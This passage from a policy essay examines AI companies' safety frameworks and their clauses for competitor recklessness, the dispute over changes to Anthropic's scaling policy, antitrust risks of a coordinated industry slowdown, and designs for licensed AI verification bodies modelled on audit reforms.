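AI companies also write their own safety rules, and several have allowed for the possibility that a competitor will be less careful. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which covers models with dangerous abilities. The company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

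Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that its protections would work for society only if other developers provided similar ones, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did.

The reasoning is that one company's caution protects few people if criminals can get the same help from a competitor's model. A rival's release reduces H, the extra harm from releasing another model. If H falls from 9 to 3 while the benefit stays at 1, the approval threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.75. But the rival's model also gives the public many of the same benefits, and if the extra benefit falls by two-thirds as well, the threshold returns to 0.90. A competitor's recklessness therefore justifies weaker safeguards only if it reduces the extra harm by a larger proportion than the extra benefit. A company that is losing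 customers has a reason to notice only the reduction in harm.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far its safeguards can fall in response to one release, but it doesn't stop a gradual decline if several companies have similar clauses and each treats the latest release as the new baseline. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met its conditions. An embedded evaluator could check this if the agreement covered decisions to release a model as well as the model's training.

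Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have a comparable provision, which allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act. According to a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, the third version of the policy went further and dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange that followed between Calvin and Amodei.

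Calvin also objected to a separate and weaker compliance framework, which he said had no binding rules on the company's internal use of models. He cited Anthropic's comment, after the White House pact, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that comment better, but defended both policy changes as necessary for flexibility.

His broader defence is what he calls a "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic shows a company can develop AI responsibly, and that rivals are much more likely to follow its example if it is among the leaders. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, including its support for a California AI safety law and its strong safeguards against biological misuse.

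These examples are evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of sales. But its strategy has the same weakness as a regulator's double mandate, because a company that must stay near the front to do good can defend almost any shortcut as a way of staying there. Outsiders can also measure its competitive position much more easily than its influence on other companies' safety. Flexible rules give evaluators less to check. METR could compare Anthropic's models with an early-warning threshold because the company had written one down.

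### The legal risk of slowing down together

If every company loosens its rules because the others might, the obvious remedy is for them to agree to hold back together. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators, partly so that companies could verify one another's promises. Cotra notes that by then OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety.

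Antitrust law makes an agreement between the companies risky. It restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, because customers usually end up with less choice or higher prices. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, the Associated Press reported. They claimed the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one.

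The subscribers have some reason for concern, because a slowdown could protect today's leaders from newcomers and delay improvements that customers have paid for. But similar public statements by several executives are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a private deal with dates and limits would be. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

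Even without an exemption, each company could reduce the legal risk by making its own commitment, not discussing release dates with competitors, and letting an evaluator report on whether it kept the commitment. Congress could also impose the same limit on every company by law. Separate commitments give no company any assurance that its rivals will make similar ones, which was the original problem. A law would solve that problem among American developers, but not between them and developers in China.

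### Licensed verification bodies

Under the draft Great American AI Act, the government's testing centre would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", private bodies that audit AI models. According to Transformer, companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. A developer could therefore still release a model after a bad report.

California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, relied on an incentive instead. The state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers that chose certification would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm. This would give developers a strong reason to take part, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. If a certifier mistakenly approved a dangerous model, victims could find it harder to win compensation.

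Licensing sets a minimum level of competence, but its effect on independence depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Official certification did not keep auditors in Gujarat honest while the factories they audited hired them. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest.

A verification scheme could borrow the Gujarat reforms. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the licensing agency would assign each developer an evaluator. It would also ask a second body to repeat some of the tests. Strict random assignment might not work, because there are few qualified evaluators and some specialise in one kind of danger. The agency could instead choose among those with the right skills and move them between companies every few years. It would also have to set the fee high enough to pay for thorough work.
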